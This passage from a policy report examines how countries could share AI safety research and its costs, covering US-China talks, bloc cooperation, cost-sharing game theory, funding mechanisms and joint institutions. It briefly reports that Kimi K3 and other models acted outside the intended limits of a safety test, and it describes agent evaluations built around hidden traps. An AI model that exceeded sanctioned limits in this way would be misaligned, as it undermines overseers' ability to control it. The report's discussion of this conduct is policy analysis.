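| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

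*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that verification and protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. It finds cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations harder, but does not advise countries to avoid it.

Verification can reveal less than evaluation. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model. A verifier could instead check the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset, without needing to learn anything else.

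The ratings are expert judgments and cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols get the best ratings partly because they record what both sides already know, so a fund that followed the table alone would pay for very little new research. The table is more useful for deciding which projects with high expected value to rule out or redesign.

### A checklist for three priorities

An official can use the four risks as a checklist for each project. If a project poses any of them, the official can then ask whether it would still be worthwhile without the risky part.

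| Question | Evaluation methods | Incident reporting | Verification of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it make frontier AI more capable? | Slightly, if developers treat a hard test as a target | No | Rarely |
| Could the rival gain more? | Yes, if it learns how to get the best performance from a model | Only if a report explains how to repeat the incident | Little, if inspectors check only agreed facts |
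| Could it expose other secrets? | Yes for weapons and hacking, no for false or biased answers | Yes, if the incident damaged critical systems | Yes, if it involves chip designs or visits to data centres |
| Could the rival do harm? | Mainly if it gets access to a model | Little, although a false alert could cause confusion | Yes, if it hides a way to fake compliance |
| What to share | Tests in many languages and ways to make tests reliable | Definitions, reporting thresholds and prompt alerts | Openly developed tools that work on any chip |

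When countries work together on evaluation, the greatest risk may come from sharing the instructions for running a test. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use such techniques to find the limits of what a model can do, but a developer can use them to improve its product. Countries can withhold these techniques and still collaborate on less sensitive problems, such as detecting whether a model trained on the test questions. Tests in many languages are particularly well suited to joint research because each country has expertise that the others lack.

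Bucknall and colleagues treat incident standards as a type of protocol. They point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories, which miss anything companies keep private. A common definition of an incident would let countries compare their records. If an AI agent broke into hospital computers in two countries, the first alert would need to include the time, the kind of target and whether the attack was continuing. The exact weakness the agent used could stay secret until the hospitals had fixed it.

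Verification needs more new research than incident reporting does. Inspectors counting chips in a data centre might also see its security systems, and a country that helped build the measuring equipment might have hidden a way to cheat. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

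They also judged in 2025 that methods for verifying computing power were at an early stage and that formal verification was inadequate for language models. Verification is therefore a strong candidate for shared funding, since any agreement to slow AI development would depend on it.

### Degrees of sharing

Rivals can share research without working in the same laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which countries carry out a project together, from coordination, in which they agree on goals and pursue them separately. Several other arrangements fall between full publication and separate work.

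| Degree of sharing | What the rival receives | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Methods, data and results | Nobody can take it back | Incident definitions, verification tools |
| Share results but not methods | The finding | The rival cannot check it | Urgent warnings |
| Run parallel tests | The other side's results on an agreed test | Both sides pay for similar work | Checking whether a safeguard works on different models |
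| Use a trusted third party | A verdict or summary | Both sides must trust the same body | Tests involving private models or secret questions |
| Do separate work on an agreed agenda | A list of topics | Little knowledge changes hands | Methods that also increase capability |

Publication is the only option on this list that produces a full global public good. Britain and Singapore let others use their testing software, Inspect and Project Moonshot, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in a pilot test. Neither began as an international project, so a country can publish useful safety tools without waiting for an agreement.

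Rivals that share only results may not believe each other. If one government announces that the other's model can help with biological weapons, the accused government may suspect a political motive and will want evidence. Parallel tests partly solve this problem because both sides can agree on the procedure beforehand and run it on their own models. They still have to trust each other to report the results honestly.

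A third party could run the test instead. The developer would supply the model, the tester would supply the questions, and neither would see what the other supplied. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials of secure computing environments suggest testers can keep their questions private in this way. Blomquist and colleagues also propose trusted intermediaries. They think countries with advanced AI that are outside the main rivalries could help, but note that the countries with the most capable systems are competing with each other.

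A single project can use several of these arrangements. Two countries studying AI-assisted hacking could publish their definition of a serious attack, run parallel tests of their defences and keep the attack code to themselves.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders first put AI on the agenda of their meetings in 2023. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scientists in the two countries had been working together for longer. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author.

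The two governments took a further step when Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue".

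The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the summit, recommended keeping expectations low but argued that the two countries should start building channels before they urgently needed them. Both have recent incidents to discuss. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident happened in July, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was later among the models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

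Several developments followed in November:

- On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.
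- On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes their different positions: Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.
- The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered nuclear weapons.

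These plans largely fit the checklist. An incident channel is a protocol, and exchanging written advice on testing carries less risk than giving the other country access to a model. But the announced terms cover talks and alerts, not joint research or a shared budget. The channel also needs more detail before anyone can rely on it. The two governments could find out what is missing by running a practice alert. One would report an imaginary AI break-in at night, and both would see who answers and what that person is allowed to do.

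Other disputes between the United States and China could still interrupt this work. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to improving relations. Keeping the incident channel separate from trade negotiations would make it harder for either side to use the channel as leverage.

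### Sharing inside a bloc

The United States is also building closer ties with a group of countries that does not include China. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. Ten countries endorsed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

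Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. None is specifically about safety research. The State Department has also said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The declaration does not name China, although it covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers.

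That last phrase could affect safety research. Six of the ten signatories were also founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Officials at one of those institutes might now hesitate to send even a low-risk testing method to Beijing because they are unsure whether an ally would call it an unauthorised transfer. Singapore's position is particularly delicate because it has endorsed the declaration and also hosts the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include staff of Chinese companies.

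Allies in a bloc can more easily share tests involving weapons or secret information about computer networks, and a smaller group may find it easier to agree on who does what. Their research becomes a club good, available only to members, which is reasonable when publishing it would be dangerous. But keeping ordinary safety methods from other countries is wasteful and leaves the bloc exposed to accidents elsewhere. An open-weight model built outside the bloc can also run on computers inside it.

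The members could avoid much of this problem by agreeing on a short list of safety work they can always share without permission, such as incident definitions and published test methods. They could use Bucknall and colleagues' protocols category as a first draft of the list.

### Does sharing help the rival or protect the owner?

The case for withholding is strongest for entangled research. A country that gives away a method cannot take it back if relations worsen. Making a rival's AI more reliable may also make it more useful to the rival's army, since commanders are unlikely to depend on a weapon that often fails. The racing models also suggest that a developer with better safeguards may use them to take more risks instead of making its systems safer.

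Bucknall and colleagues' account of industry gives this worry some support. American companies' joint ventures in China brought them customers and talent but also significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. Knowledge flowed the other way too. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI worldwide.

Rival countries have reason to share some safety research because an accident in one can harm the others. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some AI shutdown mechanisms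 might meet the same conditions, but reinforcement learning from human feedback would not have.

Secrecy can also weaken a safeguard. If only one company or government has examined it, outsiders cannot report its flaws, and its owner may trust it too much. This argument is weaker for safeguards that work only while attackers don't know the details.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's AI has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the owner of a safety method $500 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Sharing the whole method would cut the chance of an accident by a quarter, which is worth $2.5 billion a year to the owner. It would also help the rival compete, which would cost the owner $1 billion, leaving a net gain of $1.5 billion. If the owner could share only the part that prevents accidents, the benefit would fall to $2 billion and the cost to $0.1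 billion, leaving a net gain of $1.9 billion.

If the rival uses the method mainly to move faster, the chance of an accident might fall by only a twentieth, to 1.9%. Sharing the whole method would then be worth $0.5 billion to the owner but still cost it $1 billion, so a government that thinks only of its own interests would keep the method secret.

But suppose the same accident would also cost other countries $1.5 trillion. Sharing would save them $1.5 billion a year, three times the owner's net loss of $0.5 billion. Countries can therefore share too little safety knowledge for the same reason they fund too little research. The others could pay the owner $0.6 billion to release the method, and everyone would be better off.

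## Sharing the costs

A deal to share research costs has to leave every contributor better off and give each one a reason to keep paying. In the example of countries A to E, A alone pays $10 billion for 10 units of research. Spending another $10 billion would double the research and give the five countries a net gain of $3.9 billion to divide.

### Dividing the bill among five countries

Splitting the whole $20 billion in proportion to what each country has at stake would leave B, C, D and E worse off, because it would charge them for the first 10 units, which they already get free. A would pay $10 billion, B $6 billion, C $2 billion, and D and E $1 billion each. B would be paying $6 billion for extra research worth only $4.2 billion to it, while A would get twice as much research for the same money.

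A better deal starts from what each country pays now. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Country | Pays now | Pays under the deal | Value to it of the extra research | Net gain from the deal | Further gain if it alone cut its payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| B | 0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
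| E | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All five countries gain, and other divisions would also work. If they split only the new $10 billion in proportion to their stakes, A would pay another $5 billion, B $3 billion, C $1 billion, and D and E $0.5 billion each, and all five would still gain.

The last column shows why agreeing on the shares isn't enough. If D keeps its $600 million while the others pay, the total falls from 20 units to 19.4, which costs D only about $30 million. B, C and E would also do best to pay nothing, and A would do best to cut its payment to $4 billion.

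### Staying out and failing to pay

The countries could agree that the deal lapses unless everyone signs. E would then have a reason to sign, since refusing would leave it with 10 units of research instead of 20. But if E refused anyway, the other four would still gain by going ahead without it. E can work this out, so it has little reason to believe that they would let the deal lapse.

B's refusal would do more damage. At the agreed payments, C, D and E would lose money without B, so they would have to renegotiate. The best total for the remaining four countries is 14 units. B would gain $2.0 billion from the extra 4 units without paying for them, whereas it would gain $0.6 billion net by joining the original deal.

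By the same calculation, C could gain $1.2 billion by staying out, and D and E could gain $0.6 billion each. For these four countries to prefer joining, the deal would have to give them a combined net gain of about $4.5 billion, but it produces only $3.9 billion in total. So if each country expects the rest to go ahead without it, no way of splitting the cost will keep all five in.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett reaches a similar conclusion about treaties in general. He explains that when three or more countries can renegotiate, they may be unable to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation. Cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, he adds, because the temptation to free-ride is then greatest and only a severe penalty would deter it. Severe penalties also tend to hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the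 threat less believable.

An agreement therefore has to deter both non-participation (staying out or leaving) and non-compliance (joining but not doing what one promised). *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) uses the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example of failure on both counts. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target, and it later withdrew (Barrett, *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*). After the American refusal, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for carbon absorbed by their land before they would ratify. This concession kept them in the treaty but reduced what it achieved.

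The two problems are linked because a country can escape a penalty for non-payment by leaving the agreement. But an agreement that can stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating. D would gain about $570 million by leaving, and the most it could gain by cheating is the same amount, by paying nothing. A penalty large enough to prevent that would be more than enough to deter D from paying only half, which would gain it about $285 million.

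The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that a penalty can work. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and when Russia looked likely to break the rules, they implied they would restrict trade with it too. Barrett argues the threat was believable because the members expected production of the banned chemicals to move to non-members, so they had their own reason to restrict trade.

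AI safety research has no obvious equivalent. A trade ban over D's $600 million would be out of proportion, and withholding safety methods from D could cause an accident that harms everyone. A fund could more sensibly withhold grants, training places and early access to non-urgent results. These are worth much less than the penalties in the example, so the threat of losing them may persuade a hesitant government but not a determined free-rider.

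An agreement can also attract every country by requiring very little. Barrett observes that almost every country joined the UN's climate convention and all members complied, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. Officials should therefore judge a research fund by how much additional research it pays for, not by how many countries join.

### Contributions set by national income

Some international bodies require each member to pay a set share of the budget, known as an assessed contribution. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bases the shares on national income. Its finance committee checks the calculation and its council of member states approves it. Under CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions, France 13.0% (about 160 million Swiss francs) and Estonia 0.17% (about 2 million). The United Nations also bases shares largely on income,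 with a maximum and a minimum share.

Sharing costs in proportion to income needs a treaty and a budget that members accept. It provides steady funding without asking governments how much they value the research, which they would have reason to understate. But a rich country that cares little about the danger may have to pay more than the research is worth to it. If D has 20% of the five countries' income, for example, it would pay $2 billion of the new $10 billion for research worth $0.7 billion to it.

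Members may also be unable to pay. CERN waived Ukraine's whole contribution for 2026 because of the Russian invasion, and the other members agreed to cover it in proportion to their own shares. That was manageable because Ukraine's share was small. If one country provided half of a fund's money and stopped paying, the other members could not easily cover the gap.

Governments also like their contributions to be spent in their own countries. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 6% of the contracts scores 0.6, which CERN classes as "poorly balanced". These contracts give members a private reason to stay, but seeking the same balance in a research fund could direct grants to weaker projects because of where the researchers live.

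### Conditional pledges

Under a conditional pledge, each party promises a sum that it owes only if enough others promise too. Economists call this an assurance contract. The parties need to agree on a target, a deadline and someone to hold the money.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the idea to companies racing to build AI. Each company would promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, but the promise would bind only if every competitor signed. Signing is then rational for any company that prefers everyone signing to nobody signing.

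Bova and colleagues add this pledge to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, where it makes losing less painful. With the earlier lead of 0.3 and full enmity, suppose the companies pledge half the prize and regard money donated to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%. But the donations would arrive only after a company had won, too late to pay for research on making the winning system safe. They also acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

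Governments have made conditional offers before, with poor results. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other rich countries adopted the same tax. They refused, and the Community dropped the plan. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did too, and eventually settled for 8%. According to Barrett, these offers did not change what other countries did.

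In the five-country example, any one country can block the deal if the target is $20 billion. A target of $19 billion could still be met if D or E dropped out, but not if both did, so each would have a reason to wait for the other to pay.

### Matching

One of the countries can provide the match instead of an outside foundation. Suppose A keeps paying for its 10 units and offers to add $1.50 to each dollar from B. Each dollar B spends then buys $2.50 of research, so B keeps spending until 2.5 × 6/*G* = 1, which brings the total to 15 units. B pays $2 billion and A adds $3 billion. After these costs, B gains $0.4 billion and A gains $1.1 billion.

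At 10 units, another dollar of research is worth only 60 cents to B, so B would contribute nothing if the match were below 67 cents on the dollar.

Matching needs a contributor willing to make the offer and a reliable record of what the others were already spending. Without that record, B could relabel $2 billion of existing research as new and collect the match. A also has to keep paying for its original 10 units. If it cuts that spending once B has paid, the match only shifts spending between contributors without increasing the total.

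### Quadratic finance

Quadratic finance is a form of matching that rewards broad support. A project's total funding *F* depends on the contributions *c* from each of its *n* supporters:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A public fund pays the difference between *F* and what the supporters gave. If three companies give a project $4 million, $1 million and $1 million, then *F* = (2 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million. The companies have paid $6 million, so the fund adds $10 million. If one company had given the whole $6 million, the fund would have added nothing, because one supporter's willingness to pay is no evidence that anyone else benefits.

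The formula, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019, is designed to correct free-riding. In the five-country example, A would choose to contribute $5 billion, B $1.8 billion, C $0.2 billion, and D and E $0.05 billion each. The formula turns these sums into $20 billion, the best total for the group. But the countries pay only $7.1 billion of that, so someone else has to provide the other $12.9 billion, and when the contributors are governments, there may be no one to do so.

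Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests using quadratic finance within one country, where developers would contribute money and the government would top it up. The scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion. A company that secretly splits $1 million among ten fake supporters would turn it into $10 million. Friendly companies could also support one another's projects to attract larger top-ups.

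### Levies on developers

The public money for that scheme would come from compulsory insurance. Trout proposes that the government insure developers against AI disasters too large for private insurers. It would work in four steps:

1. Any developer that trains a model above a set amount of computing power must join.
2. The government estimates how much damage various disasters would do, and surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely they are.
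3. Each developer pays a fee for every training run, based on the estimated risk.
4. Part of the money supports safety research that could reduce the risk, and so the fees.

For example, if the government charged the full expected loss, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $100 million. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the method could raise large sums from the companies that create the danger.

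Honest estimates of very rare events are hard to get. The survey would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This rewards honesty if people expect most others to be honest, though no payment scheme can supply knowledge that the experts lack. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a company's own answer when setting its fee.

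In his later work, Trout favours a narrower rule that requires developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns. The specialised insurer might fund safety research, as car insurers do.

Neither plan divides costs between countries. If one country charges developers and another does not, some training may move abroad while the second country benefits from the research anyway. Two or three governments that host most of the leading developers could prevent much of this by charging similar fees.

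### Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A prize pays for a result instead of a plan. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets agreed standards once someone develops it. In 2009 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children.

Several governments could together promise $100 million for a method that stops people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. The inventor would have to publish the method, and independent testers would have to try to defeat it and fail. The governments pay nothing if no method qualifies, but they still have to agree how to split the cost, and they should deposit the money in advance so that none of them can back out after a success.

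Prizes work badly for vague goals such as "solve alignment", because the sponsors and the inventor could argue for years about whether anyone had won. They also favour teams that already have money. A team with a 10% chance of winning $100 million would risk at most $10 million on the attempt, and many university groups could not afford even that. Ordinary grants are usually better for exploratory research.

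### Three joint funds in 2026

Existing joint funds for AI safety are simpler because each backer chooses how much to give. The largest of three recent ones is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. In February 2026, the institute announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that new partners had raised the total to £27 million (about $36 million).

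| | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety call | Middle powers fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million | Up to $10 million | About $10 million |
| Main backers | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, with companies and charities | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's research agency ARIA | Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures |
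| Subject | Alignment and control of AI | Risks when many organisations' AI agents interact | How countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer |
| Size of grants | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million |
| Applications closed | September 2025 | August 2026 | October 2026 |

The Alignment Project's corporate backers are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its other backers include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards to projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The average award was about £450,000.

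Researchers at universities, start-ups and non-profits anywhere could apply, as could independent teams. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team can deliver it for the money requested. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their plans with a member of staff before a separate panel assessed them. Each backer could also add its own criteria and terms.

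The UK AI Security Institute promised in February to open another funding round that summer. *The Alignment Project* has since described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A fund that relies on voluntary contributions can disappear between rounds, which is a problem for research that takes five years.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the second fund in June, with awards due in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says projects can last one or two years and Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* seeks researchers, writers and organisers, so its grants will pay for more than technical research. It is aimed at countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, but its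 two named backers are private.

The three funds total about $56 million, less than 4% of even the lowest estimate of global spending on AI safety in 2026. The Alignment Project's share covers more than one year.

### Was the money additional?

None of the five criteria for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project covers whether the research would happen without a grant. The institute did include this condition in another programme. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

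There is some evidence that OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million paid for additional research. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money allowed the Alignment Project to support more already vetted projects in that round, rather than creating a new programme. At the average award, it would pay for about 12 projects. But some of those teams might have found money elsewhere, because charitable funding was growing quickly.

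The institute could find out by checking what happened to the 41 shortlisted projects that received no award. If most of them went ahead with other money, the 60 awards probably added less research than they appear to, but if most never started, the awards probably mattered a great deal. The comparison would be imperfect because the rejected projects may have been weaker, but it would take little more than a few emails.

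The multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has a stricter rule. It excludes commercial product development, because the money is for "work that markets would not otherwise do", and research whose main purpose is to make agents more capable. These exclusions are meant to rule out work that companies would pay for, but they don't rule out work that another charity or government would pay for. Google DeepMind notes that the call supports existing programmes at Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, so part of the $10 million may come from budgets that those two organisations had already set aside for similar work.

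### How much did other countries pay?

Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project shows how little another government may give. Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the project, about 3% of its C$29 million total at the time and about 2% of the £27 million it later reached. OpenAI, an American company, gave about ten times as much as Canada.

Canada's money was also "specifically" for Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025) in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that it went to four Canadian projects, each receiving C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. CIFAR, the research organisation that manages the money, already ran 12 other AI safety projects, so Canada might have funded some of this work without the British scheme.

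The arrangement was still useful because Canada could use Britain's call for proposals and expert reviewers, and any results Canadian researchers publish will benefit every country. But because each government paid its own researchers, the arrangement was closer to coordinated national spending than to a common fund, in which Canadian money could go to a better project in Brazil.

The institute's announcement gives no separate amount for Britain, Australia or Microsoft. OpenAI and Canada contributed about 23% of the total, nearly all of it from OpenAI, so at least that share came from outside Britain. Some of the other support was not cash. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon and Anthropic would provide computing power, and Davidson puts Amazon's part at up to £5 million in credits. Credits are useful to researchers, but a provider with spare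 processors can supply them for less than list price. A fund that publishes each backer's contribution should therefore list cash and credits separately.

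## Choosing a body to run the work and giving countries a say

Once countries have agreed how to share the cost, they still need a body to choose the projects, pay for them and publish the results. Five kinds of body could do some of this work.

| Body | Kind of good it suits | Who decides the agenda | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Summation, such as testing many systems in many languages | Each member for its own work, and the lead members for a joint project | Members lose interest or repeat one another's work |
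| Joint laboratory | Best-shot, such as a breakthrough that needs a large team and a lot of computing | A council of funders and the laboratory's director | Companies refuse access to their models, or the laboratory bets everything on one approach |
| Scientific panel | Summation, such as a review of evidence from many countries | Independent experts, within a mandate from governments | Governments politicise or ignore its findings |
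| Treaty body | Weakest-link, such as security standards that every country must meet | Member states, often by consensus | Negotiations take years, and important countries stay out |
| Small club that others may join | Weakest-link, if only a few countries pose the danger | The founders | Latecomers reject rules they had no part in writing |

A scientific panel reviews research but doesn't pay for it, so a funder that chooses one still has to find somebody to do the work.

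The choice between a treaty and a club depends partly on how quickly countries need to act. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of countries may have to deal with urgent risks first, although a club can find it harder to enlist other countries later. Outsiders are more likely to adopt a club's rules if they gain by following them. Many countries that don't belong to the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards against money laundering because they consider them in their own interest. The incentive is stronger in aviation, where countries close their airspace to flights from places that the UN's aviation agency hasn't certified.

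### The network of national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It kept the same ten members, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Sound measurement is still a public good, but it is only one part of safety research.

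The members have published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the records to see which institute did what.

| Test | Subject | Led by | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot | Singapore, Britain and the United States | None |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, for the language tests | Labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili |
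| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Singapore and Britain | Wrote fraud tasks, translated material and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results |

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test. In the part on fraud and leaks, two AI models attempted 158 tasks, some openly criminal and others harmless requests with a trap hidden in a file. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent agreed to a transfer. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people at the institutes checked those judgments. The institutes wanted to improve their methods more than to rank the models.

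This kind of work suits a network because each institute can supply something the others lack, such as fluent speakers of Korean or Farsi.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises outside testers on how to choose existing tests, bring out a model's best performance and compare automatic marking with human judgment. It doesn't cover AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, or how to interpret the results. These omissions include much of what a government would need to judge a dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that further guidance would give particular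 attention to agents.

Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the network had no formal way to admit members or make decisions. They recommended voting rights for the core members, a secretariat and joint funding. Delegates at the first meeting pledged $11 million for research on deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Because that pledge covers only one topic, it cannot replace a standing budget, which the network would need to award grants, buy computing time for a member that has none or promise to continue a study for five years.

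The network also depends on its members' goodwill. The United States helped to lead the pilot but took no part in the third test. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members presumably promote their own interests too, but the network has no staff of its own to represent the common interest.

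*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that each institute specialise and that members accept one another's test results, which would reduce duplication. But the article warns that a political dispute could end the cooperation and leave a member without a service it had stopped providing for itself. At least two institutes should therefore be able to run any test that matters in an emergency.

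China is not a member of the network, although Chinese representatives attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and signed the summit's declaration, which supported an inclusive research network, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* In February 2025, China launched a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The network's members can download and test Chinese open-weight models without help. But they can't easily learn what Chinese testers find before a model's release, or expect Chinese developers to follow guidance that no Chinese institution helped to write. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest admitting some Chinese researchers or organisations as associates or observers, which would be enough for joint work on incident definitions.

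### The Safety Project and the comparison with CERN

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory modelled on CERN and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and agreements with AI companies would give it access to their models. Leading researchers would work there on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It would publish its safety findings, but its members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions, which would give a country a private reason to join.

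The comparison with CERN is most convincing for equipment. CERN's members share particle accelerators that few of them would build alone, and a shared AI laboratory could run experiments that no university can afford. But CERN had no commercial competitors when it began in 1954, whereas private companies own most of the best AI models and compete to sell access to them.

China, Russia and the United States are all members of ITER, the international fusion project, which shows that rivals can share a laboratory. When they signed, fusion was decades away from earning anyone a profit, so they had less to lose by sharing the research. ITER is also many years behind schedule, and a similar delay would be a serious failure for a laboratory studying AI systems, which change every few months.

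Companies may refuse to give the Project enough access to their models, which are their most valuable property, because its staff could copy them or learn how to build similar ones. Ho and colleagues reply that the Project could restrict its membership and limit what each researcher sees. Many tests only require researchers to send questions to a model, and work on a model's inner workings may not need the newest one. This reply is stronger than it was in 2023 because anyone can now examine open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. But these models don't help researchers study faults that first appear in the most capable systems, so a government might have to order companies in its country to provide access to those systems.

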